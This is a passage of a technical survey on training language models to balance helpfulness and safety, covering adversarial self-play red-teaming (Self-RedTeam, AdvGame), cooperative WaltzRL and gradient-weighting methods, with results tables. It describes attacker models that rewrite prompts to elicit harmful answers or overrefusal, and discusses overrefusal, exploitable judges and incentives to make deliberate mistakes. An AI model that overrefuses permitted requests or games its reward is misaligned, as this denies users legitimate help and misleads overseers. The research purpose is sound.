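Raw win rates satisfy this condition, and so do log-odds, which turn the game back into ordinary reward maximisation when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Shi and colleagues point out that some preference models in use can break the condition, because the probabilities they give for the two orders of a pair need not add up to 1. A developer can make them add up to 1 by scoring both orders and averaging. The guarantee has little to do with safety, however, since all three answers in the wasps' nest cycle belong to the Smith set,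 including the toxic one.

**Matching a target mixture.** If 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent another, always giving the first ignores almost half of them. One proposed target gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. In the three-answer example, this is the 67/24/9 mixture that ordinary RLHF produces with β = 1, whereas the unregularised game gives A every time.

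Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth Ψ can fix this. More generally, if all ties have the same payoff and every other payoff is a smooth function of the ratio between the two answers' target probabilities, no such function makes every possible target the game's only equilibrium. A payoff that also depends on the number of possible answers can do so, but for text that number is unknown and enormous.

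This limit is less of a loss for safety than it may seem, because a policy that matched opinion would give a harmful answer 49 percent of the time if 49 percent of people preferred it. But the theorem does rule out a simple way of controlling harm, in which the developer chooses how often A should appear, say 2 percent of the time, and writes payoffs of this kind to produce that rate. The proof doesn't cover games with a KL penalty, which can have mixed equilibria even when there is a majority winner. The mixture then depends on β, w and the reference policy, as the table of β values shows.

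### Adding a constraint to the game

None of the games in Munos et al., Wang et al., Tiapkin et al., Shi et al. and Formenti et al. includes a separate limit on harm, but one could be added mathematically. If both policies must keep their average cost below a budget b, the set of permitted policies is still convex, so an equilibrium still exists. Each player would then have a multiplier λ and maximise its win rate minus λ times its own cost.

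In the cycle, a budget of −0.9 limits A to 5 percent of answers. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium is then 5 percent A, 95 percent B and no refusals, with λ = 0.05. B makes up the other 95 percent because it beats C, and C beats only A, which is now rare. In the hidden-weight example, the same budget gives the same mixture at w = 0.7, while at w = 0.6 the policy always answers B. When a few raters change their minds, harm therefore rises from 0 to at most 5 percent, instead of to 100 percent as it did without the budget.

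The drawback is that this again requires a calibrated cost model, and the budget still limits only an average. Training could also oscillate in two ways, between the policy and its opponent and between the policy and the multiplier. The second anchor of Nash Prox addresses the first problem and the optimistic updates of Li and colleagues address the second, but their convergence proofs treat the problems separately and don't automatically carry over to a game that combines them.

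## Training two models together: adversarial and cooperative games

In a preference game, both players answer prompts that the developer supplies, so training can miss the requests that a model handles worst. Other methods give the second model a different job. In adversarial games, it writes prompts that expose the first model's weaknesses, while in WaltzRL, a cooperative game, it comments on the first model's drafts.

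### An opponent that writes the prompts

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, set out the basic adversarial game. An attacker μ writes a prompt x, a defender π gives an answer y, and a reward model scores the answer:

max over π, min over μ: E[r(x, y) − D(x)]

D(x) measures how much the prompt differs from earlier ones in wording and meaning. The attacker is therefore rewarded both for lowering the defender's reward and for writing new kinds of prompts. Training alternates between 200 PPO steps for the defender and 400 for the attacker. The KL penalty limits how far each model moves from its own previous version, so over many rounds it does not keep the defender close to the original model.

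Without D(x), the attacker's best strategy is to keep sending the prompt where the defender scores lowest, so the defender learns little about other prompts. The table shows the share of harmful prompts in each of three test sets that received an unsafe answer.

| Training | Anthropic red-team prompts | BeaverTails | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 30.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% |
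| Ordinary RLHF | 10.9% | 8.3% | 24.1% |
| Game without the diversity term | 9.3% | 7.8% | 21.9% |
| Game with the diversity term | 4.5% | 3.4% | 14.4% |

Training against an adaptive attacker alone barely improved on ordinary RLHF. Most of the gain came when Zheng and colleagues also rewarded the attacker for varied prompts. With an attacker trained against a fixed model, this reward made the prompts more varied but no more effective against other models. When the attacker and the model were trained together, the reward made the prompts both more varied and more effective.

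These results provide no evidence about the balance between helpfulness and safety. The reward is the probability a classifier assigns to the answer being safe, so a defender that refused everything would score almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues leave helpfulness to future work.

The game provably approaches a Nash equilibrium, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. The proof assumes that each player solves its problem exactly in every round, and it applies to the average policy across rounds, not the final policy. The experiments compare the game with ordinary RLHF but not with training that uses a Lagrange multiplier.

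### Self-RedTeam: a zero-sum game with harmless prompts

Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, adds harmless requests to the game and trains a single model to play both roles. The attacker starts from a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its intent, so that the defender is more likely to misjudge it. The defender receives only the rewritten version. A judge model, WildGuard, then classifies whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal.

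The defender gains or loses one reward for the harmfulness of its answer and another for refusing or not refusing correctly. The attacker gets the opposite amount. If each reward is worth 1 point, the defender's totals are:

| Defender's answer | Harmless prompt | Harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 0 | −2 |
| Safe answer that isn't a refusal | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | +2 |

For the wasps' nest question, the safe method (B) scores 2, while the toxic answer (A) and the refusal (C) both score 0, so the attacker can win by provoking either overrefusal or harm. But the payoff doesn't measure how helpful an answer is. A vague, harmless reply also scores 2, and on a harmful prompt a flat refusal scores higher than a safe answer that offers useful information.

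On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, self-play without a correction for quality cut the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, from 37 to 21 percent. Adding supervised training on the original model's answers restored it to 38 percent. The game may not have caused the whole drop, because the self-play model also wrote out private reasoning before each answer. A version without that reasoning kept a win rate of 38 percent.

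### What the safety theorem covers

The theorem in *Chasing Moving Targets*, that the defender answers safely at a Nash equilibrium, concerns a simplified game. An unsafe answer scores −1, a refusal scores 0 and any other safe answer scores between 0 and 1. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. At an equilibrium the attacker is already doing as well as it can, so the defender's payoff must be −1.
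3. The defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything. It would therefore gain by changing its strategy, which contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium.

A game with two prompts shows how little this guarantees. The first is the wasps' nest question, where A scores −1, B scores +1 and C scores 0. The second is a request whose only safe answer is a refusal. Suppose the attacker always sends the second prompt and the defender always refuses it, for a payoff of 0. Because the wasps' nest question is never sent, the defender's answers to it don't affect the payoff, and the attacker has no reason to switch to it as long as those answers score at least 0 on average.

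| Answer to the wasps' nest question | Average score | Still an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Always B (safe method) | +1 | Yes |
| Always C (refusal) | 0 | Yes |
| A (toxic fumes) and B half the time each | 0 | Yes |
| Always A | −1 | No |

A defender that refuses every prompt therefore satisfies the theorem, even though the payoff rewards helpful answers. The defender in the third row is worse because it gives the toxic answer half the time. This is possible because the proof assumes that the defender has one fixed answer to each prompt, whereas a language model samples from many. With sampling, the argument limits only the average score, so it has the same weakness as an average cost budget.

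The theorem also defines "safe" as whatever the reward model scores as safe, so the guarantee doesn't cover harm that the reward model misses. And it requires a safe answer that never scores below zero. The proof uses refusal as that answer, but refusals may not meet this requirement in training. If the reward for correct refusal were larger than the reward for harmlessness, refusing a harmless prompt would score below zero, and below a harmful answer.

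For a defender with fixed answers, the proof doesn't need an exact equilibrium. It still works if the amounts the two players could gain by deviating add up to less than 1 point. But measuring the attacker's possible gain means finding the prompt on which the defender does worst, which is the problem the game was supposed to solve.

The actual training also differs from the theorem's game. Half the original requests are harmless, and half of all requests reach the defender without rewriting. The defender therefore keeps training on harmless prompts, so refusing everything would lower its reward. However, this setup prevents the attacker from sending its most damaging prompt every time, as the second step of the proof requires it to do.

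The experiments are better evidence for Self-RedTeam than the theorem. These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with both harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of requests written to confuse a model's safety training:

| Training | Harmful answers | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74% | 99% | 37% |
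| Defender only, plus supervised training | 51% | 99% | 36% |
| Self-play | 27% | 96% | 21% |
| Self-play, plus supervised training | 37% | 97% | 38% |

Self-play clearly improved safety beyond what the defender learned from a fixed set of prompts. The supervised training that restored answer quality reversed part of this safety improvement.

The paper reports some signs of instability. An attacker trained against a fixed defender became repetitive, using a single tactic in 86 percent of its prompts, whereas no tactic exceeded 30 percent in self-play. The researchers also had to standardise the scores for the two roles separately so that one network could learn from opposite rewards. Without private reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 53 percent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with 94 percent for the full method. None of the comparisons includes a Lagrangian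 method, so they don't show whether a multiplier trained on the same prompts would balance the two errors better.

### AdvGame: why the payoffs should not be opposites

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* introduced AdvGame in December 2025. AdvGame uses separate models for the attacker and defender, on the grounds that a model that can write harmful prompts will necessarily be unsafe as a defender.

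It also drops the zero-sum payoff. Suppose the attacker finds a prompt that makes the defender produce gibberish. Gibberish is a bad answer to any request, so in a game with opposite payoffs the attacker wins. It can then keep winning this way without exposing any real safety problem. AdvGame instead gives each player its own goal:

| Original request | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
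| Harmful | Deflect: offer safe, related information | Make the defender comply |
| Harmless | Comply | Make the defender deflect |

A gibberish response neither complies nor deflects well, so the attacker gains little from it. To win, the attacker must make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. A separate check rejects rewritten prompts that change the original meaning. The preference for deflection over refusal also improves on Self-RedTeam's payoff, because a safe and informative answer no longer loses to a flat refusal.

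AdvGame applies a KL penalty to each player for moving away from its reference model. For any given prompt, the defender's best policy then has the same exponential form as in ordinary RLHF, and it doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt. Given the defender's policy, the attacker's best policy also has this form. Each problem has exactly one solution, so the two solutions together are the game's only Nash equilibrium.

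The KL penalties also rule out the odd equilibria of the two-prompt game, because the attacker sends every prompt with at least a small probability, so the defender's answers to all of them matter. But they also leave the defender with some probability of giving a harmful answer, so the equilibrium is not perfectly safe.

The argument assumes *tabular* policies, which can set the probability of every answer to every prompt separately. It also assumes that the defender sees the original request and whether it is harmful, but the deployed defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If that prompt could have come from either a harmful or a harmless request, the better answer depends on which kind produces it more often, which the attacker influences. The defender's best policy then depends on the attacker, so the argument no longer shows that there is only one equilibrium. The argument also does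 not show that training reaches an equilibrium.

**Training.** Both models learn from comparisons, because the researchers expect a judge model to be more reliable when it compares two answers than when it scores one. Each step has four parts:

1. The attacker writes two versions of each request.
2. The defender answers each version twice, and the judge picks the better answer.
3. The judge compares the attacker's two versions by the better answer that each one drew. The attacker thus prepares for a slightly improved defender, much like the optimistic methods for constrained training.
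4. Both models update on their preferred and rejected texts.

AdvGame-DPO-MD updates the models with the DPO loss. AdvGame-IPO-MD uses a squared loss, which pushes the gap between the preferred and rejected texts toward a fixed value and doesn't assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The "MD" refers to an idea from Nash-MD, which is to generate the texts for the next step with a moving average of each model's weights instead of its latest weights.

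These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The HarmBench and WildJailbreak columns give percentages, and Arena-Hard scores general answer quality.

| Model | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| AdvGame-DPO-MD | 4.7 | 8.5 | 94.4 | 61.3 |
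| AdvGame-IPO-MD | 4.7 | 7.8 | 91.6 | 64.4 |
| AdvGame-GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 93.6 | 51.5 |

The DPO version is far safer than the original but refuses modestly more harmless requests. Its score on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, stayed at 71.8 percent. Two automated attacks that adapt to the model and write readable prompts succeeded 7 and 10 percent of the time, compared with 45 and 49 percent against the original. An attack that uses unreadable text still succeeded 25 percent of the time, slightly more often than against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame excludes such attacks from training by design.

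Percentages from different papers are not comparable, even on the same test. The untrained Qwen model that scores 70 percent in the table gave harmful answers to 86 percent of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts in *Chasing Moving Targets*, where the answers were judged differently.

**What produced the improvement.** The researchers removed one part of AdvGame-DPO-MD at a time and measured harmful answers on WildJailbreak again:

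| Version | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Full method | 8.5% |
| Attacker learns the format but not to attack better | 16.6% |
| Judge scores each answer individually | 30.8% |
| Latest models generate the texts, instead of the moving averages | 49.5% |

An adaptive attacker helped, but the pairwise judge and the moving averages helped much more, so most of the fall from 69.6 percent doesn't depend on the attacker learning. A developer who can't afford to train two models could keep the attacker fixed and still get much of the benefit.

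The version with individual scores also suggests that training curves can be misleading. It appeared to earn higher rewards on validation prompts than the full method, but its final model was less safe. The judge that produced those rewards was probably easier to exploit.

GRPO was the least stable algorithm. In the Qwen runs, its rewards fluctuated strongly and the defender's validation reward declined. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it reduced harmful answers on WildJailbreak to 1.5 percent, but the model then answered only 46 percent of the harmless requests, down from 99 percent. AdvGame-DPO-MD had the same problem on Llama, but less severely, and answered 70 percent. The researchers attribute this to a weaker attacker that produced too few difficult harmless prompts. They say better tuning or rewards might help GRPO. They compared AdvGame with other adversarial and safety-training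 methods, but not with a Lagrangian one.

In both AdvGame and Self-RedTeam, the game affects the defender largely through the prompts it trains on. The payoffs already determine what counts as a good answer to a clear prompt, regardless of who sends it. The mix of harmful and harmless prompts therefore matters as much as the equilibrium, and the attacker's skill can change that mix.

### WaltzRL: one model drafts and the other gives feedback

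*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) introduced WaltzRL, which trains two models to cooperate rather than compete. A *conversation agent* drafts an answer and a *feedback agent* checks it. The feedback agent writes private reasoning, two true-or-false labels ("unsafe" and "overrefusing") and a message. If either label is true, the conversation agent reads the message and revises its answer; otherwise, the user gets the draft. The experiments allow one revision.

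The conversation agent's reward is 1 if its answer is neither harmful nor an overrefusal, and 0 otherwise. WildGuard classifies whether each answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. A refusal counts as an overrefusal only if the prompt came from the harmless part of the training data.

The feedback agent's reward depends on three quantities:

- **Improvement (I)** is the reward of the revised answer minus the reward of the draft, so it can be +1, 0 or −1. It is 0 if there is no revision.
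- **Label correctness (L)** is 1 if both labels match the judge's, and 0 otherwise.
- **Format (F)** is 1 if the output follows the required format, and 0 otherwise.

With the weights that Zhang and colleagues used, the full reward is

0.65 · I · L + 0.25 · L + 0.10 · F

Suppose the conversation agent refuses the wasps' nest question, so its draft earns 0. The feedback agent correctly marks the draft as overrefusing but not unsafe, explains that the question is harmless, and suggests describing a method that avoids fumes. The conversation agent then gives the safe method, which earns 1. I, L and F are all 1, so the feedback agent earns 0.65 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 1.00.

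The table compares this turn with four others, all in the correct format. The last column leaves out the term 0.25 · L, as the second stage of training does.

| Draft | Feedback agent's label | Final answer | I | L | Full reward | Stage 2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Overrefusing (correct) | Safe method | +1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Refusal | Overrefusing (correct) | Refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
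| Refusal | Unsafe (wrong) | Safe method | +1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Safe method | Neither (correct) | Safe method | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Safe method | Unsafe (wrong) | Refusal | −1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

**Why improvement is multiplied by label correctness.** In the third row, the message led to a better answer, but the label was wrong. Without the multiplication, the feedback agent would earn 0.75 for this turn and could learn to write useful messages while neglecting the labels. The labels must stay accurate because they determine whether the user gets the draft or a revision. Zhang and colleagues found that label accuracy suffered during training when they removed the multiplication.

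Because of the multiplication, the reward never subtracts anything for making an answer worse, as the last row shows. A good draft gets a revision only if the feedback agent has labelled it wrongly, and a wrong label makes the product zero.

**Why there are two stages.** Towards the end of joint training, most drafts are already good. If the feedback agent still earned a reward for correct labels alone, it could do well by approving almost everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the training:

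1. **Stage 1** freezes the conversation agent, whose drafts still contain plenty of faults. The feedback agent learns the format and the labels from the full reward.
2. **Stage 2** trains both agents and drops the separate reward for correct labels. The conversation agent practises both first drafts and revisions.

Dropping that term creates an incentive to intervene too often. In stage 1, if revision always fixes a real fault, flagging a draft increases the expected reward only when the chance of that fault is above 22 percent. In stage 2, any chance is enough, because wrongly flagging a good draft earns the same 0.10 reward as approving it. On OR-Bench, a test of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, the share of prompts receiving feedback rose from 30 to 43 percent in stage 2. This fits the calculation, though other changes in training could also explain it. On ordinary requests,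 the trained agent intervened only 6.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.6 percent for an untrained one.

### How much the second model adds

Both agents in the main experiment started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training used 20,000 prompts, half adversarial ones from WildJailbreak and half harmless but sensitive ones from OR-Bench. It used no other helpfulness data.

| System | Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | Overrefusal, OR-Bench |
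|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.0% | 45.3% |
| Original model with a safety filter | 16.0% | 48.7% |
| Two untrained agents | 19.4% | 18.3% |
| Original model told its true labels | 10.6% | 28.2% |
| One model trained on the same reward | 13.2% | 11.9% |
| One trained model with a safety filter | 7.3% | 20.7% |
| WaltzRL | 4.6% | 9.9% |

WaltzRL reduced unsafe answers from 39.0 to 4.6 percent and overrefusal from 45.3 to 9.9 percent. A single model trained on the conversation agent's reward achieved nearly all of the reduction in overrefusal. The second agent's main contribution was to cut unsafe answers from 13.2 to 4.6 percent without the extra refusals that a safety filter causes.

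The filter replaces a suspicious answer with a refusal, so it can only make overrefusal worse. Feedback can correct both unsafe answers and overrefusals, depending on its content. In the fourth row, the original model was told in a standard sentence whether its draft was unsafe or overrefusing, based on the judge's own labels, but it still refused 28.2 percent of harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model needs a reason before it will answer a question that looks risky.

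Removing parts of the method had different effects on the two errors:

- **Training only the feedback agent** in both stages gave 8.1 percent unsafe answers and 22.4 percent overrefusal.
- **Leaving out stage 2** gave 11.7 and 35.1 percent.
- **Rewarding the final answer instead of the improvement** gave 11.5 and 6.9 percent. Overrefusal was lower than with the full method, so the improvement reward shifts the balance towards safety instead of improving both sides.

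The figures may overstate how well the trained systems perform, because WildGuard both supplied the training labels and judged the tests. This affects the comparison with the original model more than the comparison with the single trained model, which was also trained on WildGuard's labels. The prompts in the table also resemble the training prompts. On FORTRESS, a test from a different source, unsafe answers still fell from 40.4 to 6.2 percent, while overrefusal barely changed, from 6.0 to 5.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues tested only fixed prompts, and acknowledge that attacks that adapt to the system would be harder to resist.

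The conversation agent's general ability changed little after training. Its score on MMLU rose from 68.0 to 68.1 percent, and its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 34.8 to 33.8 percent.

WaltzRL's improvement requires running both models. After training with Self-RedTeam or AdvGame, a single model can answer users, but WaltzRL needs the feedback agent to check every draft, and sometimes needs a second answer. An attack must therefore get past both models. Zhang and colleagues consider the delay similar to that of a safety filter, but a developer still has to store and run a second 8-billion-parameter model.

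### Cooperation without a convergence guarantee

WaltzRL is a game in the sense that two models learn from separate rewards, but Zhang and colleagues don't prove that it has a good equilibrium or that training converges. Training could still end with useless feedback that the conversation agent ignores. But WaltzRL starts far from that outcome, since even the untrained pair reduced both errors. Stage 1 then makes the feedback more useful before the conversation agent begins training.

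The stated objective also doesn't match the training. The objective is to maximise the sum of both agents' rewards over the whole exchange. With the stage 2 weights, a good first draft gives the pair a total of 1.10 (1 for the draft and 0.10 for the feedback agent's format), while a bad draft that is repaired after feedback gives 1.75. Maximising this sum would encourage the conversation agent to make mistakes for its partner to fix. In practice, each agent learns only from its own reward on its own turn, so a bad draft still gets no reward. A developer who adapts the method should keep those rewards separate.

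During stage 2, the rewards for drafts and final answers both rose. The main sign of instability in the results is the drop in label accuracy without the multiplication. Zhang and colleagues did not compare WaltzRL with a Lagrangian method either. Their reward treats an unsafe answer and an overrefusal as equally bad, which amounts to fixed weighting. A developer who needs unsafe answers below 1 percent cannot set that limit directly and would have to change the reward or the mix of prompts and retrain.

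## Balancing through data, labels and gradient weights

In Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, much of the benefit came from the prompts that the defender trained on. A developer can also choose those prompts directly, change the labels, or change how each training step combines helpfulness and safety. These methods don't need a learned multiplier or a second player, but each still has a setting that controls how much safety counts.

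### Equilibrate RLHF: three kinds of safety data

Equilibrate RLHF does not solve a game, despite its name. Tan and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, first mixed increasing amounts of safety data into about 260,000 general training examples. As the safety data increased, the model's general ability fell and its safety did not improve steadily. They call the result an "over safe" model, which refuses more often without recognizing what makes a request dangerous.

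They trace unsafe answers to two causes. The model may not know that something is dangerous, or it may fail to respond safely to a harmful request. They sort prompts accordingly:

| Type | What the prompt contains | What limits safety |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit harmful data | A dangerous fact or term without bad intent, such as a question about trying the drug phenazepam | Mostly the model's knowledge |
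| Implicit harmful data | Bad intent without an explicitly dangerous term, such as an insult aimed at the people of a region | Mostly its training in how to respond |
| Mixed harmful data | Both | Both |

One experiment fixed the number of implicit examples at 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 and raised the number of explicit ones from zero to 100,000. Safety on both types improved at first, then the implicit score levelled off while the explicit score kept rising. Going beyond 3,000 implicit examples made little difference. This makes sense if declining malicious requests is a general habit, while recognising each dangerous substance requires knowing a separate fact. For example, training a model to handle insults won't teach it that acetomorphine is heroin.

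Tan and colleagues settled on 10,000 explicit, 3,000 implicit and 1,000 mixed examples, but no training method raised the explicit score to 0.9. When they let the model look up information and check its own answer, the score rose from 0.729 to 0.901. This supports their explanation, although they added both aids at once, so the self-check may account for part of the gain.

### The mask and the neutral zone

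The second half of the method changes which parts of an answer the model learns from. Ordinary DPO treats a whole answer as preferred or rejected, but a rejected answer can contain perfectly good advice. Tan and colleagues score each token (a word or part of a word) and multiply its learning signal by a mask:

M = 1 if the token is in a preferred answer and r > b, or in a rejected answer and r ≤ b; otherwise M = 0

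Here r is the token's reward and b is a baseline, normally the average reward in the batch. Because rewards are noisy, a token close to the baseline could keep switching between good and bad. A second version therefore adds a *neutral zone* of width δ on each side:

M = 1 if r > b + δ; M = 0 if b − δ ≤ r ≤ b + δ; M = −1 if r < b − δ

With invented rewards, a baseline of 0 and δ = 0.2, the two masks treat pieces of the wasps' nest answers like this:

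| Text | Answer | Reward | First mask | With neutral zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good question" | Preferred | +0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Wait until dusk" | Preferred | +0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| "Good question" | Rejected | −0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Keep pets away" | Rejected | +0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| "Fill the loft with fumes" | Rejected | −1.2 | 1 | −1 |

The first mask encourages "Good question" in one answer and discourages it in the other. The neutral zone ignores it in both.

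Tan and colleagues compare the zone to a Schmitt trigger, an electronic switch that has separate thresholds for turning on and off and keeps its current state between them. Their formula has no such memory, so a reward that wavers around b + δ still switches a token's weight between 1 and 0. The −1 also needs care in PPO, where a bad token usually already has a negative advantage, and multiplying that advantage by −1 would make the token more likely.

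### Less data, but a private test

These are the results for Llama-3-8B. The safety scores are the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmless, and the last row averages twelve general benchmarks.

| Test | Original | DPO, 20,000 safety examples | DPO, 60,000 | Equilibrate RLHF, 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.954 | 0.972 | 0.993 | 0.982 |
| WildChat, selected prompts | 0.806 | 0.903 | 0.952 | 0.935 |
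| Bal-Safe | 0.538 | 0.709 | 0.776 | 0.902 |
| Average helpfulness | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.598 | 0.679 |

Equilibrate RLHF kept the model's general ability using less than a quarter as much data as the larger DPO dataset. But its safety lead comes entirely from Bal-Safe, a set of 10,000 difficult prompts from the researchers' own search app. The researchers have not published this set because it contains prohibited material. On the two public sources, DPO with 60,000 examples was safer than Equilibrate RLHF.

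A comparison on Qwen2-7B helps to separate the effect of the mask from that of the data. With 14,000 safety examples each, ordinary DPO scored 0.753 on Bal-Safe and masked DPO scored 0.902. Ordinary DPO with 60,000 examples scored only 0.766. The choice of data therefore seems to have reduced the number of examples needed, while the mask produced most of the safety gain.

The mask raised the Bal-Safe score by 0.150, but it raised the scores on separate tests of implicit, explicit and mixed prompts by only 0.059, 0.024 and 0.091. This is puzzling because Bal-Safe consists of the same three types of prompt. The mask may work better on Bal-Safe's prompts, but outsiders can't check that without the data.

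The helpfulness average covers exam questions, reasoning, mathematics and code, so it would not show whether a model refuses harmless questions, such as ones about painkillers. Neither comparison includes a method with a Lagrange multiplier.

The labels can also reflect a definition of safety that the developer doesn't share, and better proportions of data can't correct that. In one of the paper's examples, a user describes a stranger with a racial slur and asks how to stay safe, and the approved answer is a flat refusal. In another, the approved answer to a question about Beijing in the 1980s leaves out a sensitive political event of 1989. Many developers would call the first answer an overrefusal and the second censorship.

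### Combining two gradients

Other methods keep the data fixed and change how each training step combines the two objectives. An objective's *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the model improves that objective fastest. When the helpfulness gradient g_h and the safety gradient g_s conflict, following their unweighted average can improve one objective and worsen the other.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, chooses the weighted average with the smallest length:

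minimise ‖α g_h + (1 − α) g_s‖², with α between 0 and 1

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α = (g_s − g_h) · g_s / ‖g_h − g_s‖²

If the result falls outside the range from 0 to 1, α takes the nearer endpoint. If both gradients are drawn as arrows from the same point, the chosen direction d runs from that point to the closest point on the line segment joining their tips. Unless this closest point is one of the tips, d is perpendicular to the segment, so d · g_h = d · g_s and both objectives improve at the same rate.

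Take the untrained model in the wasps' nest example, with one adjustable score per response and no KL penalty. For A (toxic fumes), B (the safe method) and C (the refusal), the gradients are

g_h = (1/3, 0, −1/3) and g_s = (−4/9, 2/9, 2/9)

The inner product of the two gradients is −2/9, so they conflict, and following either one alone damages the other objective. The formula gives the weight α = 7/13 and the combined direction d = (−1/39, 4/39, −3/39).

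| Direction | Change to A | B | C | Gain in reward | Gain in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | +0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | +0.222 | −0.222 |
| Safety only | −0.44 | +0.22 | +0.22 | −0.222 | +0.296 |
| Plain average | −0.06 | +0.11 | −0.06 | 0 | +0.037 |
| Minimum norm (MGDA) | −0.03 | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.017 | +0.017 |

The gains are rates of change for a very small step, and safety means negative cost. A step in the minimum-norm direction makes the safe method more likely and both bad answers less likely.

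### Why a Pareto-stationary point need not be safe

MGDA stops when the shortest weighted average of the gradients is zero. Such a point is called *Pareto-stationary*, and no small change from it improves both objectives at once. This condition does not limit how much harm remains. If the policy mixes only A and B, every increase in helpfulness reduces safety, so every mixture is Pareto-stationary, including one that is almost entirely A.

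We can work out where training ends. A mixture with a share a of toxic answers has a reward of 1 + a and a safety of 1 − 2a. The untrained model has a reward of 1 and a safety of 1/3. When steps are very small, reward and safety improve by the same amount, so a = 2/3 − 2a. Training therefore stops with 22 percent toxic answers.

If training starts instead from the model already trained for helpfulness, which gives A 67 percent of the time, the same calculation ends at 64 percent. A constrained method would reduce helpfulness to get below its limit, whereas MGDA takes only steps that make neither objective worse. With MGDA, the safety of the final model therefore depends on which starting model the developer chooses.

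A Pareto-stationary point need not lie on the Pareto front. For example, a model that almost always refuses rarely samples a better answer to learn from, so the helpfulness and safety gradients are both close to zero and training can stall.

### GAPO: the same idea with rescaled gradients

MGDA's equal rates also depend on the units of the scores. If the cost model in the example used numbers ten times as large, MGDA would end with 32 percent toxic answers instead of 22. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this imbalance by dividing each gradient by its length raised to a power p before finding the smallest combination. GAPO then favours the objective with the longer gradient, which the paper takes to have more room to improve.

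With p = 1, both gradients have length 1. By symmetry, the closest point is then halfway between them, so with two objectives GAPO adds the two normalized gradients. In the example, this improves reward at a rate of 0.032 and safety at 0.036. Multiplying all costs by ten no longer changes the direction, an advantage over a multiplier, whose safe step size shrinks sharply with the same change. With p = 2, the direction again depends on the units of cost.

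The P-GAPO variant replaces the equal halves with weights the developer chooses, so it is fixed weighting applied to gradient directions instead of scores. The update rule is worth checking before implementing GAPO, because the paper's appendix applies the calculated weights to the original, unrescaled gradients. Taken literally, that rule with p = 1 would be ordinary fixed weighting, with each gradient weighted by one half.

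Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the Safe RLHF data. To save memory, they calculated the weights from only the last layer's gradients. The table gives average scores on held-out prompts, where harmlessness is the negative of the cost.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| PPO on helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
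| PPO on safety only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Both versions of GAPO beat MGDA on both scores, so the rescaling helped. These scores came from the same reward and cost models that guided training. GPT-4o, which judged helpfulness and harmlessness on separate prompts, also preferred GAPO with p = 1 to Safe RLHF.

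The comparison with Safe RLHF is much less informative. The starting model's average cost was −1.78, already below the budget of zero. Li and colleagues suspect that the multiplier therefore fell quickly and left safety with little weight. Safe RLHF met its budget, and the constraint did not require a lower cost, although nearly a third of its answers were harmful. A fair test would have set the budget near −8, the average cost that GAPO reached.

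P-GAPO did better than ordinary fixed weighting when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, and slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8, so rescaling seems most useful when a developer wants a fairly even balance. Neither GAPO nor P-GAPO lets the developer specify a maximum rate of harm.

### PAMA: avoiding the gradient calculation

Comparing full gradients takes a lot of computation when a model has billions of parameters. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) replaces them with the advantages that PPO already calculates. Its method, PAMA, sets every negative advantage to zero, then chooses the weights that minimise the square of the weighted average of the advantages. This problem has a closed-form solution, in which the weighted average equals the smallest advantage and is therefore zero if any advantage is zero.

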